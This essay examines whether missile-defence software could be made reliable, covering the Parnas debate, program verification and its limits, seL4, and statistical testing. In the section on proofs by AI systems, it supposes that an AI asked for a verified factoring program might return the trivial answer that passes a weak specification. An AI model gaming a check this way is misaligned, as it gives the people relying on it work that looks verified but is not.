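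The Eastport Study Group recommended that different companies supply different hardware and software, so that a mistake in one part would be unlikely to recur in others. It also asked for research on whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes, since the method would lose much of its value if they did. Diversity probably protects better against bugs than against unanticipated situations, because the companies would all have relied on much the same intelligence about Soviet weapons, with the same gaps. For example, three teams could have written different programs for the radar at Thule and all failed to allow for the moon.

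The panel proposed simulation for conditions that no test could reproduce. Engineers would run the real software against simulated attacks, using several simulators built by different groups so that the results could be cross-checked. They would introduce faults on purpose, as NASA did in training, and "red teams" would invent attacks to defeat the system. After deployment, engineers would feed simulated data to the satellites in orbit. Commander James Offutt, of SDIO, had told Mohr in July that he was convinced simulation could provide realistic testing, though he granted that current programming techniques would probably not be reliable enough.

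A red team is a sensible way to look for things that designers have missed. A simulator can run far more battles than any test range, but only with attacks that somebody has imagined. The panel wrote that simulation could "largely (but not completely)" replace traditional tests. It also wanted to keep some coordination between groups, such as to stop too many warheads from reaching the same area, and admitted that this would be hard to test except by simulation. A later study for SDIO, the *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, found that the testing technology it expected to be available fell short of what the system would need.

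The loose design dealt well with some of Parnas's six features. It would let the defence survive the loss of satellites, make its parts easier to change, and reduce the load on each computer. It would help less with unfamiliar targets, and it could not give anyone time to correct the software during an attack.

### The debate at MIT

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility sponsored a public debate on the question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1985. Jacky, who was in the audience, recalls that the national press covered it. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum argued that the software was not feasible. Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, and Charles Seitz, who had edited much of its report, argued that it was.

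Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, used recordings of the debate to teach engineering students how to analyse arguments. In his summary, Seitz argued that engineers understand hierarchies well, and that a hierarchy suited both the physical layout of the system and the way information would be condensed as it travelled upwards. He said that dividing the software into modules along the same lines would make it easier to build reliably. Cohen cited the space shuttle's software as an example of a large and complex program that worked. Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch up to the last second, whereas the president cannot telephone Moscow and ask for a delay.

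Both sides had already cited the space shuttle as evidence. Parnas pointed to a flight that could not start because events inside its computers had happened in the wrong combination. The Eastport Study Group answered that such errors had delayed launches but that none had appeared in the critical software for ascent and descent. This distinction matters because a missile defence could tolerate many faults as long as its essential functions kept working. However, the shuttle's engineers knew which functions were essential and could test them under conditions much like the real ones.

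Bowyer judged that Parnas was essentially right and that Seitz had not refuted him. He caricatured the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". That may be fair to the speeches but not to the panel's report, which discussed testing at length and offered the independence of the parts as its main solution.

Bowyer also compared SDI with five other computer applications, including telephone exchanges, nuclear power plants and fighter jets. He checked each for six difficulties, including having to respond in real time, interpret raw sensor data and cope with an intelligent opponent. Only SDI had all six. The fighter jet came closest, but its software is flight-tested and repeatedly corrected, as SDI's would not have been.

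### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, thought the critics were claiming more than computer science could support. Several drafts of his objections survive in the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, though it is unclear whether he sent or published them. In *Computing for SDI*, written in July 1985, he argued that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex programs from being verified. He said that nobody could know what the software would have to do until the physical devices were chosen, and that a figure of 10 million instructions was as good or bad as any other. He added that many existing programs had parts for handling emergencies too dangerous or expensive to create for a test. Programmers made those parts reliable by using simulated conditions harsher than the real ones, and mathematical methods could also prove parts of a program correct.

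His best example was the program that AT&T used when it changed to electronic telephone switching. He said it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. He probably didn't know the program well, because he gave its length as about 10 million instructions in July and as nearly 50 million lines in a *Statement on SDI* (1985) drafted in August.

If he was right about the telephone switch, his example contradicts Herbert Lin, a researcher at MIT, who said that summer that "no program works the first time". It is weaker evidence against Parnas, because telephone engineers can study how callers behave, callers are not trying to defeat the exchange, and engineers can correct the software over months and years of service.

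McCarthy was right that there is no such law, though some critics had written as if there were. The August draft quotes Anthony Ralston, who said there was no prospect of anyone writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines in the foreseeable future. But according to Bowyer, Parnas explicitly said at MIT that his argument did not depend on the size of the software. In his drafts, McCarthy says little about Parnas's actual argument, that nobody would know what the system had to face. McCarthy wrote that the programs must adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons, and that mathematical proof would therefore be especially important. But he also said that any proof would need a simulated environment, and that the people who wrote it would have to guess what the enemy might do.

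He did notice that the Soviet Union's devices for getting past the defence would also contain computer programs that were hard to debug, a point the critics tended to leave out. Soviet engineers could not have practised against the real American system, just as Americans could not have practised against a real Soviet attack.

In a further *Statement on SDI* (1985), drafted in December, McCarthy agreed that the critics had pointed out real difficulties, but accused them of jumping to the conclusion that nobody could overcome them. He believed that software had caused far fewer failures than hardware in the space programme, and had taken up only a small part of most military budgets. If so, there was room to spend much more on it. He acknowledged that he had formed these impressions from newspapers, and proposed a survey of large projects to find out what share of their failures, delays and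 extra costs came from software. The survey would have given both sides better evidence than anecdotes, but it would have been hard to apply to the main question, because most of the projects surveyed would have been ones that engineers could test and correct in use.

Each side also doubted the other's motives, though neither side's motives affected whether the software would work. McCarthy thought his colleagues were exaggerating their expertise to help a political cause. Parnas wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued, and that some people privately agreed the software was impossible but wanted the research money.

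### What Congress's experts concluded

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment for an independent study and specifically asked whether the software was feasible. The office put Parnas and Seitz on its advisory panel. It delivered a classified report in August 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Pentagon over what it could publish. The public version, *SDI* (1988), appeared in May without its last three chapters, which dealt with ways of attacking or evading the defence.

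Its foreword called developing dependable software "a formidable challenge" because the software is hard to test realistically. The office agreed with Parnas about why the task was hard but did not call it impossible.

The Los Angeles Times editorial *Catastrophic Failure*, which called for Congress to halve the programme's budget, was blunter. It said there was "a very good chance" of a catastrophic failure the first and only time the country needed the system, and that people might never be able to depend on the software without fear of failure. A short news item in the same paper, *The World* (1988), reported only that the software might fail on that occasion, which is closer in tone to the office's own foreword. The Pentagon responded that some of the more damaging criticisms rested on old information.

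The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from a think tank that supported the programme, answered that critics had wrongly assumed a single huge program in a command centre on the ground. It said that many small computers, in orbit and on Earth, could each run a separate package, so that one failure would not bring down the rest. The Eastport Study Group had made the same argument, and both versions have the same weakness if the packages are all based on the same mistaken idea of the attack.

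There was some evidence that connecting parts can cause problems that none of them has alone. Adams describes an exercise with the military's worldwide command network, which had passed messages satisfactorily in routine use. Its performance fell sharply when operators connected more regional centres. The example supports both the panel's wish to keep connections loose and Parnas's warning that a system can behave differently under the load it was built to handle.

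### How good is good enough?

By 1990 the two sides agreed on more than the public argument suggested. Adams found agreement that SDIO needed a specific design for battle management before it developed the software, and a national centre for simulated tests. Both sides expected errors to remain in the finished program and accepted that no rehearsal could match a real attack.

Parnas and his critics disagreed about what the defence was for. Parnas took Reagan's speech literally and asked for a system that would let the country stop worrying about nuclear missiles. Cohen, in Adams's account, regarded any progress towards a missile defence as a major accomplishment. The Eastport Study Group expected the first deployments to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, not to provide a near-perfect defence. It hoped that by 2000–2010 no planner could be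 reasonably assured of success. McCarthy likewise noted that a deterrent need not be perfect.

SDIO's own aims had moved in this direction by 1988. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the first of three planned phases was supposed to reduce Soviet confidence and force the Soviet Union to adjust its plans. Making missiles obsolete had become the aim of the third phase. The office thought the first-phase system, if built on time, might destroy between a few and a modest fraction of the attacking warheads, depending on Soviet countermeasures.

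The software problem matters less with the more modest aim. A Soviet general who knew that the American software might fail would also have to consider that it might work, so the defence could discourage an attack even if neither side knew how reliable it was. Parnas's essays do not refute this argument, because they assess the goal that Reagan had announced.

But uncertainty that deters an enemy is of little use to a government that wants to depend on the defence. The Eastport Study Group also looked forward to a time when the United States would no longer have to depend solely on the threat of retaliation. That would require American leaders to trust the system, which Parnas said they could not do. An imperfect defence is also less attractive if it tends to fail all at once. A shield that reliably stops half the warheads stops as many on average as one with an even chance of stopping all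 or none, but only the first lets a government plan on some of its cities or missile silos surviving.

The less demanding standard still had support after the Cold War. Bowyer records that in 2001 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said the United States was likely to deploy some anti-missile systems before it had finished testing them. Rumsfeld argued that even a defence that did not work properly would make an adversary hesitate.

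### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered work on a new national missile shield in January 2025, and his administration later named it Golden Dome. It is again supposed to include interceptors in space, so Parnas's six features are a reasonable test for it.

Some of the problems Parnas described have become less severe. Computers are much faster than in 1985, so designers can leave more spare capacity for unexpectedly heavy loads. Battle management also has precedents now, because armies have used regional missile defences in several wars. In those wars engineers could correct software between attacks, as they did after a Patriot battery failed in 1991. A system that had to stop only a few missiles from a small country would also face fewer surprises, lose fewer of its own parts and be easier to test.

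Against a large attack by Russia or China, the most important features of the problem seem to remain. The attacker would still choose the decoys, the timing and which parts of the shield to destroy first. The main battle would still last about half an hour, too short for engineers to find and correct a mistake. Tests can pit real interceptors against real targets, and simulators can now run far more battles than the Eastport Study Group had in mind, but the system would still get its first full-scale test in a real attack. The panel's old question about shared flaws would also apply to a network of many satellites made to the same design, which would be easy to produce in quantity but could all fail for the same reason.

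## Can designers foresee every condition of use?

Mathematical proof seemed to offer a way around the lack of realistic tests. McCarthy thought proof would be especially important for missile defence, but Parnas objected that it needs a trustworthy specification. Brian Smith's *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a 1985 congress of physicians opposed to nuclear war, made a more general objection.

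Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In 1969 Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, called programming "an exact science" because he believed people could in principle work out everything a program would do from its text. Rapaport (2007) reproduces the passage in *Can Programs Be Verified?* By 1985, according to Smith, the Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on verification, and General Electric hoped to use it on washing machines. Smith thought that a proof would not have prevented the false alarm that the moon set off in 1960, and that people could not sleep more easily even if every nuclear warning system had one.

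### Why a proof stops at the model

Smith began with how designers work. If a hospital wants a computer to give patients drugs, the designers have to decide how to represent how quickly the body absorbs a drug. They might make the rate proportional to the patient's weight or body surface area, or use a formula that includes age and sex. The program then uses no other information about the patient.

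Every such model is incomplete. The drug program leaves out the patient's taste in music, and a hospital's blueprint shows the beams but not the proteins in the wood. Smith saw these omissions as necessary rather than careless, because someone who tried to take account of everything would never act.

However, a system acts on the real world, including the parts its designers ignored. A drug, for example, affects the whole patient. A robot reaching for a wheel on a conveyor belt will grip it only if the wheel's position matches the model. With sensors, the robot can detect a miss and try again, so feedback corrects some errors. Smith pointed out that this helps only when small mistakes are tolerable.

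A proof of a program shows that a machine following the program will do what the specification describes. A specification might ask for one milk delivery to every shop by the shortest route, and the program would list the turns and stops. Programmers write both in terms of the same model, and nobody compares that model with the world. Smith said that no theory existed of how to do so. A proof of the Thule software would therefore not have prompted its designers to consider the moon. Smith wanted computer scientists to call the result of a proof "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

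A specification can fail to capture what its author wants even when the program does not interact with the outside world. Smith's example is a program that splits a number into factors. The specification requires that, given a number C, the program produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The program returns 1 and C for every number, and the proof is sound because 1 × C = C. If the programmer adds the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, the program could still return −1 and −14.

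The programmer might then require both numbers to be greater than 1. This rules out the negative pair, but no program can meet the new specification when C is 13 or any other prime. Anyone attempting a proof would discover this and have to decide what to do about primes. Smith agreed that attempting a proof is useful because it forces people to spell out what they want. But a proof exposes only disagreements between the program and the specification, and both may omit the same thing.

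Smith illustrated how much people leave unsaid by imagining an order for a refrigerator from an outside supplier. The contract might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a volume of half a cubic metre, no more than 200 watts of power and a manufacturing cost below $100. These terms do not exclude a flimsy plastic bag, or a machine that weighs over a ton and flings things across the kitchen when someone opens the door. They also omit the conditions of proper use. A good refrigerator will not stay cold if its owner unplugs it or puts a working toaster inside. Nobody can write down every such condition, so buyers and suppliers rely on common sense for the rest.

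In practice, people buy refrigerators without much trouble. Manufacturers have made millions of them and heard customers complain about the bad ones, so they have learned most of the unwritten conditions that matter. The builders of the Thule radars had no comparable experience in 1960.

Smith thought that simulation had the same weakness as proof. Programmers build a simulator from a model of the world, usually much like the one the designers used, so it tests the program against the designers' own assumptions. For example, if Thule's designers had built a simulator, they would probably have left the moon out of it.

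This somewhat understates the value of simulation, which can reveal unexpected interactions between familiar conditions. Engineers can also feed recorded radar signals into the software, which include whatever the antenna picked up, whether or not anyone recognised it. But they could not use a recording of a Soviet nuclear attack, because none had ever happened.

### A list with no natural end

AI researchers had met the same difficulty when they tried to write down everyday knowledge. McCarthy called it the qualification problem. Suppose a program contains the rule that someone with a rowing boat can cross a river. The rule holds only if there are oars and rowlocks, they are unbroken and fit each other, the boat does not leak, and nobody has chained it to the bank. Anyone can go on adding conditions, and nothing shows when the list is complete. The fallen tree in the directions to a friend's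 house is another example.

McCarthy's remedy, published in 1980, was to let a program assume that nothing prevents an action unless it has information to the contrary. If it later receives such information, it withdraws its conclusion. This allows the program to act without a complete list of possible obstacles. People seem to reason in much the same way.

The method deals well with exceptions that someone has added to the program or that the program can detect. It does not help when an unlisted condition fails and the program receives no sign of the failure. A warning system built on McCarthy's principle would probably still have mistaken the moon's echo for a nearby object until someone added information about the moon. Like DARPA's expert systems, though, it would have been easier to correct.

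### The quarrel over program verification

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) attacked verification six years before Smith and on different grounds. It argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, rework it and use the result. Some errors still survive for years, such as the flaw in an 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which went unnoticed for eleven.

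De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would ever study the proof of a program closely. They imagined a 300-line program with a proof of 20,000 dull lines. Real specifications were also long (the French national railway alone had more than 3,000 rates of pay) and changed so often that a proof would soon be out of date. They also noticed, as Smith later did, that the step from what people want to a formal specification can never itself be formal.

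De Millo and colleagues warned that faith in a proof could make failures worse. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, had made no special provision for errors while a program was running, because they expected none. De Millo and colleagues compared this attitude with confidence in the Titanic.

The journal that had published the article printed a set of letters, *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, in November 1979. Many were congratulatory. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, and that a general election cannot decide the matter. Another supporter of verification answered the practical objections, arguing that much of an old proof still holds when programmers change one part of a program. The letter added that a computer can check a proof too long for anyone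 to want to read, much as people already trust a compiler without reading its output. But the same supporter conceded that mathematics cannot establish what users want, so a verified program might still send a customer a cheque for $0.00 if its specification did not forbid it.

In another of the letters, Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, wrote that mistakes in specifications were much more serious than bugs. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, whose staff spent 48 per cent of their hours maintaining and improving programs. Of that time, 17 per cent went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, and 40 per cent on improvements for users. These figures support him only loosely, because some improvements meet new wants rather than correct mistakes in the specification. Hill added that users discover a bad specification very quickly. This helps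 with payroll software, but the users of a missile defence would discover the mistake during an attack.

The philosopher James Fetzer restarted the quarrel nine years later. *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (Fetzer, 1988) argued that people can prove things about an algorithm, a logical structure, but not about a program running on a machine, a physical process, so no proof could guarantee what a computer would do. Ten researchers answered in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart et al., 1989), that nobody in the field had promised such a guarantee and that Fetzer was attacking a parody. Fetzer replied that he was attacking Hoare. He had some grounds for this, since Hoare had looked forward to confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which allows for hardware failure but not for a mistaken model.

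The mathematician Jon Barwise gave the most useful assessment of this dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He treated verification as applied mathematics, in which people prove things about a model and rely on its resemblance to the real thing. Computers resemble their models very closely because people designed them to, but the model of a computer's surroundings and users is usually much less accurate. Citing Smith, Barwise wrote that many so-called bugs are really situations or uses that nobody anticipated. Fetzer was right that a gap exists between a program and a running machine, but it is much narrower than the gap Smith described.

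In a draft called *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) disagreed with both attacks on verification but made a similar distinction. He compared it to the difference between ordering people to do something and getting them to do it. His example was an airport landing-control program that might be required to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program does this is a purely mathematical question, but safe landings also depend on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft and the absence of any aircraft outside the system.

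McCarthy thought that a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft would also allow people to prove safety within it. But his five conditions are subject to his own qualification problem. For example, they do not mention a snowplough on the runway.

### Leaving things out without getting them wrong

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied aircraft accidents, wrote the most detailed reply to Smith. In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), he said he would certainly sleep better if all the systems Smith worried about really could be proved correct. His main objection was that a description can omit things and still be exactly true. "My jacket is red" can be true even though it leaves out the pockets. Similarly, someone who counts five oranges in a bowl ignores almost everything else about them, but the count can still be correct.

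Ladkin also borrowed an argument from the philosopher George Berkeley. If designers could reach the world only through models, they could not tell a good model from a bad one. Since they can sometimes tell, they must have some direct knowledge of the world, and they could put that knowledge straight into a specification.

Ladkin concluded that engineers can prove some systems correct, barring hardware failures. These include some programs that do pure mathematics and some whose specifications contain only safety properties, which are requirements that certain things never happen. Engineers can also prove that a system with human operators behaves properly if the operators do their part.

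This defeats Smith's claim in its most general form, but Ladkin accepted that people may be unable to establish precisely that a missile warning system, or Smith's drug dispenser, does what its users intend. His jacket example also helps to show that an omission is dangerous when a program's conclusions hold only if the omitted thing is absent. Describing the jacket's colour without mentioning its pockets is harmless because the description implies nothing about pockets. But a radar program that matches every echo to a recent pulse in effect assumes that no echoes come from the moon, and some do. Ladkin's argument from Berkeley shows that designers can know relevant facts about the world, but it does not help them identify the ones they have overlooked.

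### What the seL4 proof covers

De Millo and colleagues were too pessimistic when they predicted that a verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a real-life program. By 2009 Klein, Andronick and colleagues in Australia had proved that the code of seL4, a kernel, always follows a specification of how the kernel should behave. A kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls what other programs may do. The proof rules out whole classes of common bugs, including crashes. Few people would want to read such a proof, but a computer has checked each step.

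In 1985, Smith put the limit of verification at programs of several hundred lines. That was probably too low, since *Program Verification*, an early University of Texas survey, mentions a verified program of more than 4,200 lines. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 of assembler, a symbolic form of the processor's own instructions. The Pentagon estimated that missile defence software would be more than a thousand times as long.

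Verification also has a limit in principle. As Symons and Horner (2019) argue in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, no method can determine whether a program satisfies its specification for every program and every specification. Researchers can still prove particular programs correct, and Symons and Horner doubt that any working researcher was hoping for more.

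seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel's proofs. The proof assumes that the assembler code, about 340 lines in one version, is correct, and it leaves out about 1,200 lines of startup code. It also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The team argues that such a list is an advantage because a user can examine a few clear conditions instead of thousands of lines of code.

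Two entries on the list bear directly on Smith's argument. First, one part of the proof depends on conditions for how memory behaves while the kernel runs, and the team says readers have to trust that it found them all. This is the qualification problem again, in a small and well-understood setting. Second, the proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every route by which they could, and the team says the model does not. It omits timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

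An omission on a published list is much less dangerous than one nobody foresaw, such as the moon at Thule, because users can decide whether it matters to them and guard against it. But the team could list timing only because it already knew about it. The assumption that the hardware behaves as predicted also covers every hardware flaw nobody has thought of, and users can't learn from it where to look for those flaws.

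The seL4 team accepts most of what Smith said. It writes that every method of verification ends in assumptions about the physical world, which people have to check by other means. In its summary of the proofs, the team adds that users may expect properties of the kernel that nobody has yet proved. June Andronick, who helped write the proof, tells users in the slides *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that "verified" does not mean free of bugs.

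The proof is still very valuable, largely because a kernel deals mostly with processors and memory, which people designed and described in manuals. Few of the programs that run on a kernel operate in such well-specified conditions. Even with a perfect kernel, the Thule computer would have run the same radar program and raised the same alarm.

### Proofs by AI systems and about them

Proofs like this one took a great deal of expert labour, and AI may now supply much of it. By 2025 and 2026 language models could write many proofs in the formal languages that proof checkers accept. Their mistakes matter little because the checker rejects any faulty step. Proofs that need less human labour would weaken the practical objections of De Millo and colleagues, since a machine could repair the proof each time someone changed the program.

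Smith's objection would still apply, and the factoring mistake might become more common. If someone asks an AI system for a program and a proof that A × B = C, the easiest program that passes the check returns 1 and C. People would still have to read the specification carefully to notice what is missing, and they would have fewer chances to notice it because they would not be writing the program themselves.

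Some researchers want to prove that AI systems are safe. In 2024 a group that included David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a program that proves the system will meet the specification if the model is right. Such a proof shows relative consistency in Smith's sense, and the group stated that the guarantee is relative to the model.

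Such a model need not be exact, and this is the best answer to Smith. The designers of a drug pump can allow for a wide range of absorption rates instead of assuming one, and prove that the dose is safe throughout that range. Forgetting the effect of age on absorption then does not matter, as long as the true rate lies within the range. But the dose could still be harmful if they forgot that another medicine makes a normal dose dangerous. They could widen the model to allow for that as well, but if they allow for enough possibilities, they can no longer prove that any dose above zero is safe.

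Designers can also have the system watch for readings that should be impossible under the model, and switch to a simpler mode when they occur. The pump, for example, could stop and call a nurse. This works only if the unforeseen condition shows up in the readings and a safe fallback exists. A missile defence system under attack has no obvious safe fallback, because holding fire may be the worst thing it could do.

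The value of a proof therefore depends heavily on what is being proved. Engineers could prove that the pump's software will never order more than a fixed amount per hour with a good description of the computer and hardly any of the patient. To prove that the pump will never harm anyone, they would need a model of every patient it might treat. Similarly, proving that an AI system cannot send a certain command without a valid code is more manageable than proving that a general-purpose AI system will do no serious harm, which would require a model of the people it deals with. Barwise thought modelling the solar system was easy compared with such a task.

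### Which omissions matter

No model is complete, but very little follows from that alone. Smith wrote that people need models to build toasters and televisions, and most bridges stand even though their designers' models were incomplete. To show that a computer should not control nuclear weapons, he also needed to show that the designers had left out something that will actually occur, that the program will then do the wrong thing, and that the consequences will be serious. He offered one good example of an omission that mattered, a false alarm set off by the moonrise, and even that did little harm. His warning that there would always be another moonrise is a forecast, and his argument about models does not establish how often to expect such failures.

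Designers can foresee conditions of use more easily in some settings than in others. Smith borrowed the idea of "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and relationships are regular and well defined, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Warehouse stocks and the flight paths of approaching airliners come fairly close to this, but conflict negotiations do not. A single system can involve both kinds of domain. Telephone companies model lines and connections very well and can predict how heavily people will use them, but nobody could model what the callers will say.

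Designers are more likely to make serious omissions when a system faces an opponent, even if its surroundings are otherwise regular. In DARPA's example, flight paths are easy to model until pilots start choosing them to confuse a radar.

The most direct evidence would be a record of how systems in similar use have failed. It would have to separate failures caused by unanticipated situations from those caused by bugs and broken parts, and show whether the first kind becomes rarer as engineers correct the designers' model. The known false alarms at Thule and NORAD are too few to provide such a record, and with nuclear weapons a single disastrous failure could outweigh many harmless ones.

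Smith suggested looking for ways to slow weapons down through treaties. He applied his argument to people as well as machines, and thought that a person deciding within seconds whether to destroy Europe should worry everyone as much as a computer doing the same. Slower weapons would leave the designers' models just as incomplete, but would allow more time to discover a mistake before anyone acted on it.

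## How much reliability can testing demonstrate?

Engineers who cannot prove that a system suits its operating environment can still run it and count its failures. They can notice that a radar program has reported the moon as a missile without knowing how the program works. However, counting very rare failures takes a very long time.

### Three billion hours without a failure

If a system fails at a constant average rate of r failures per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. A system that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing and a 5 per cent chance of running for 3,000.

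Testers do not know r, so they infer its likely range from test results. A system that fails once every 1,000 hours or more often has at most a 5 per cent chance of running for 3,000 hours without failing. If a system does run that long without failing, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours. For any target, the failure-free test must last about three times as long as the average time between failures that the testers want to claim. For a system that acts only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, they count trials instead of hours.

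Airliners have a much stricter target. American regulators want catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one in a billion hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

| Failure rate to be shown (95% confidence) | Hours needed with no failure | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines | Hours needed with one failure |
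|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years | 47 million |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years | 4.7 billion |

The last column applies only if the testers don't change the program after it fails. If they repair it, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, should restart the testing.

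The target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system meeting the target would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once. An airliner may also have many such systems. Some targets were stricter, such as one failure in a trillion hours for a processor on urban trains.

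Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. With one machine on test, the average wait for a single failure would be more than a million years. With 10,000 machines it would be 114 years, and they thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten machines. They concluded that statistical testing could not establish such reliability.

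They found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs only about 16 months of testing to meet the same target. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, and its designers can do little to reduce that rate.

Faster computers have since made long simulated tests easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted this but wrote that the doubt then moves to whether the simulated environment and the method of checking the answers are right. They also objected to being credited with a universal limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. For example, a shutdown system with a few lines of code is much easier to assess than an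 air traffic control system.

### What repairs add

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so a program should improve during the test. Reliability growth models use the intervals between past failures to predict how reliable the repaired program is, so testers don't have to restart the test after every repair.

Butler and Finelli tried the idea on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of its inputs after the first repair, but on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the flight-control target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that testers would wait about 340,000 years to see it. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

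Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate.

In 1984, E. N. Adams at IBM (not the Adams who wrote the 1990 thesis on missile defence) studied faults in large programs. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults he studied each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single customer would almost certainly never encounter any particular one of them. But a program with 1,000 such faults would still fail because of them about once every five years, and even one such fault has a failure rate more than 20 times the airliner target.

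Adams found that most of the benefit of repairs came from removing a small number of frequent faults early in a program's life. Later repairs can do more harm than good, because programmers sometimes introduce a new fault while removing one that hardly mattered. Littlewood and Strigini noted evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving for this reason.

This partly supports both sides in the dispute over missile defence. Repairs make failures much rarer, but the remaining faults may be too numerous to ignore even if each one causes failures too rarely for testing to find it.

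### Starting with other evidence

Assessors rarely judge a program by test results alone. They may also know that its programmers are competent, that earlier versions worked well, or that someone has proved parts of it correct. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine such evidence with test results. Before testing, an assessor uses the evidence to assign probabilities to possible failure rates, then updates those probabilities as results come in.

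Littlewood and Strigini began with an assessor who has no particular opinion about the system's reliability. After the system has run for t hours without failing, this assessor should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore justifies an even chance of only a thousand more, far short of a billion hours.

An assessor who already has a strong opinion of a system can claim more reliability than the tests alone support, but most of the claim then rests on that opinion. In one example, an assessor wants to conclude, after a thousand hours of testing, that a system has a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failure. To reach that figure, the assessor must have put the chance at about 46 per cent before testing began.

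A company's good record does not easily justify a strong opinion about its next system either. If all of its n previous projects succeeded, and nothing else is known, the standard estimate of its chance of succeeding again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90 per cent after eight successes. But counting those eight projects as successes requires first showing that each system was extremely reliable, which is the original problem.

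In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini gave more weight to another kind of belief, the "probability of perfection", which is the chance that a program has no faults that could make it fail, however long it runs. Careful design and mathematical proof are more naturally evidence of perfection than of any particular failure rate, because their purpose is to eliminate faults.

Conservative Bayesian methods can reduce the amount of testing needed. The assessor states one probability, such as the chance that a program is perfect, and assumes the worst about everything else. If the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the program is perfect, the test needed for 95 per cent confidence in the airliner target falls from 3 billion hours to about 750 million, which would still take 85,000 years on one machine.

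The saving is much larger if the assessor asks instead whether the program will fail at all during the life of the fleet. Even without a test, the chance of a failure is at most 10 per cent, because only an imperfect program can fail. This is roughly the risk that the airliner target allows. If the fleet then flies for a million hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next million hours is at most 2.6 per cent. For the assessor with no opinion, it would be 50 per cent.

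This is a strong reply to the claim that people can never have good grounds for relying on such software. It does not contradict Butler and Finelli, who wrote about what statistical tests can establish. But it depends heavily on the 90 per cent, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Smith's objection to proofs applies to "perfection" too. To use the calculation, the assessor would have to be 90 per cent sure that no unanticipated situation will ever make the system fail. That may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a well-understood reactor. For the radar at Thule, the assessor would have had to be 90 per cent sure that the designers had not overlooked anything, such as the moon, that could make the system fail.

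Other researchers have defended more modest calculations. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warned that people who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Schneidewind (1997) argued in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* that reliability predictions, together with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing, could increase trust in the space shuttle's flight software.

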